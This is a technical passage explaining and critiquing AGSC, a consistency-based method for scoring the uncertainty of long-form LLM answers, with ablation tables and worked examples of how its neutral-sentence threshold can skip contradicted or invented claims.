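Luo and colleagues use neutral verdicts to decide what to do with each sentence. Their method, AGSC, starts with five responses to a prompt and judges the first against the other four:

1. For each sentence in the first response, average the classifier's three probabilities over the other four responses.
2. If neutral doesn't have the highest average, keep the sentence and score it with contrasted entailment.
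3. If neutral does have the highest average, find the gap between the average entailment and contradiction probabilities.
4. If the gap is 0.1 or less, skip the sentence. It has no effect on the final score.
5. If the gap is more than 0.1, split the sentence into single facts, score each with contrasted entailment and average the results.

AGSC then groups the remaining text by theme and gives more weight to the themes that take up more of the response.

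For example, AGSC handles two sentences from answers about the film *Black Swan* differently. One begins "In summary" and calls the film a layered, dark exploration of the pursuit of perfection. AGSC skips it because the other responses neither support nor contradict it. The other sentence says that Darren Aronofsky directed the film and co-wrote it with Mark Heyman. Another response confirms the director but lists different writers alongside Heyman. AGSC splits the sentence and scores the claim that Aronofsky co-wrote the film on its own, so the two facts that the other response supports no longer raise its score.

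Luo and colleagues tested the sorting step on answers by GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows correlations between uncertainty and factual accuracy, where −1 is best. Pearson is the ordinary correlation, and rank correlation uses only how the answers are ranked.

| Version | Biographies: Pearson | Biographies: rank | LongFact: Pearson | LongFact: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −0.708 | −0.665 | −0.370 | −0.461 |
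| No sorting | −0.512 | −0.520 | −0.292 | −0.461 |
| Fixed 0.5 for sentences it would skip | −0.540 | −0.540 | −0.201 | −0.295 |
| Neutral probability given half weight | −0.564 | −0.514 | −0.198 | −0.257 |
| No grouping by theme | −0.679 | −0.622 | −0.204 | −0.307 |

Sorting improved the Pearson correlation by almost 0.2 on biographies and by 0.08 on LongFact, where it did not change the rank correlation. Grouping by theme made more difference than sorting on LongFact.

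The rows for no sorting and half weight come closest to directly comparing contrasted entailment with half credit, assuming the two versions are otherwise the same. Half credit did slightly better on biographies by Pearson correlation and about equally well by rank correlation, but it did much worse on LongFact by both measures. Changing the credit for neutral verdicts therefore isn't reliably better than leaving them out.

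The gain from sorting may not carry over to other models. Luo and colleagues ran this breakdown only on GPT-4.1-mini, where the full method did much better than LUQ on biographies (−0.708 against −0.548). For Llama3-70B the difference was small (−0.339 against −0.322). They also found that a threshold of 0.1 worked best on the same two sets of prompts they used for the main results, so those results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

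#### When a neutral sentence passes the threshold

The gap between a sentence's average entailment and contradiction probabilities can't be larger than their sum, which is 1 minus its average neutral probability. A sentence can therefore pass the 0.1 threshold only if its average neutral probability is below 0.9. For neutral biography sentences, the reported average was above 0.95. If that figure was computed from probabilities already averaged over the four responses, fewer than half of the neutral sentences can have passed. The reported share of 30–50% would then be close to the maximum, and most of the sentences that passed would have done so narrowly.

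If the figure describes single comparisons, passing is easy. With a classifier that is always nearly certain, the rule reduces to counting responses:

| Support | Contradict | Silent | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | skip |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 | split |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | split |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | skip |

The last row shows a mistake in the rule. One response supports the sentence and another contradicts it, which is good reason to doubt the sentence, but AGSC discards it as irrelevant. Using the sum of the two probabilities instead of the gap would avoid this, because the sum would be 0.5.

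The right threshold also depends on the number of responses. With 20 other responses, a single clear contradiction creates a gap of only about 0.05, so AGSC would skip a sentence that it would have split with only four. A user who draws more samples would need to lower the threshold.

#### What skipping hides

The first row of the table is the greater concern for hallucination detection. If a model invents an award and no other response mentions it, the gap is close to zero and AGSC skips the sentence. Skipping it has the same effect as giving it the average score of the rest of the response.

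Suppose a biography has ten sentences. The other responses support four of them, with scores of 0.95, and never mention the remaining six. Without the weighting by theme, AGSC would give the biography a confidence of 0.95, while the mean entailment probability over all ten sentences would be about 0.39. The high score is reasonable if the six sentences are opinions or true minor facts, but far too high if the model made them up.

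The results on biographies suggest that skipping these sentences works better than giving them all 0.5. They don't show whether skipping works better than counting the sentences fully against the response, as entailment probability does, because Luo and colleagues didn't include that version in the breakdown. But in tests by Bouchard and colleagues, entailment probability was the best of the three basic scores on biographies.

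Skipping sentences saves time. AGSC took about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic, mainly because it split far fewer sentences into facts. A checker that must score every claim could keep this saving by marking the skipped sentences as unverified instead of removing them. Readers would then know which parts of the answer no other response had confirmed.
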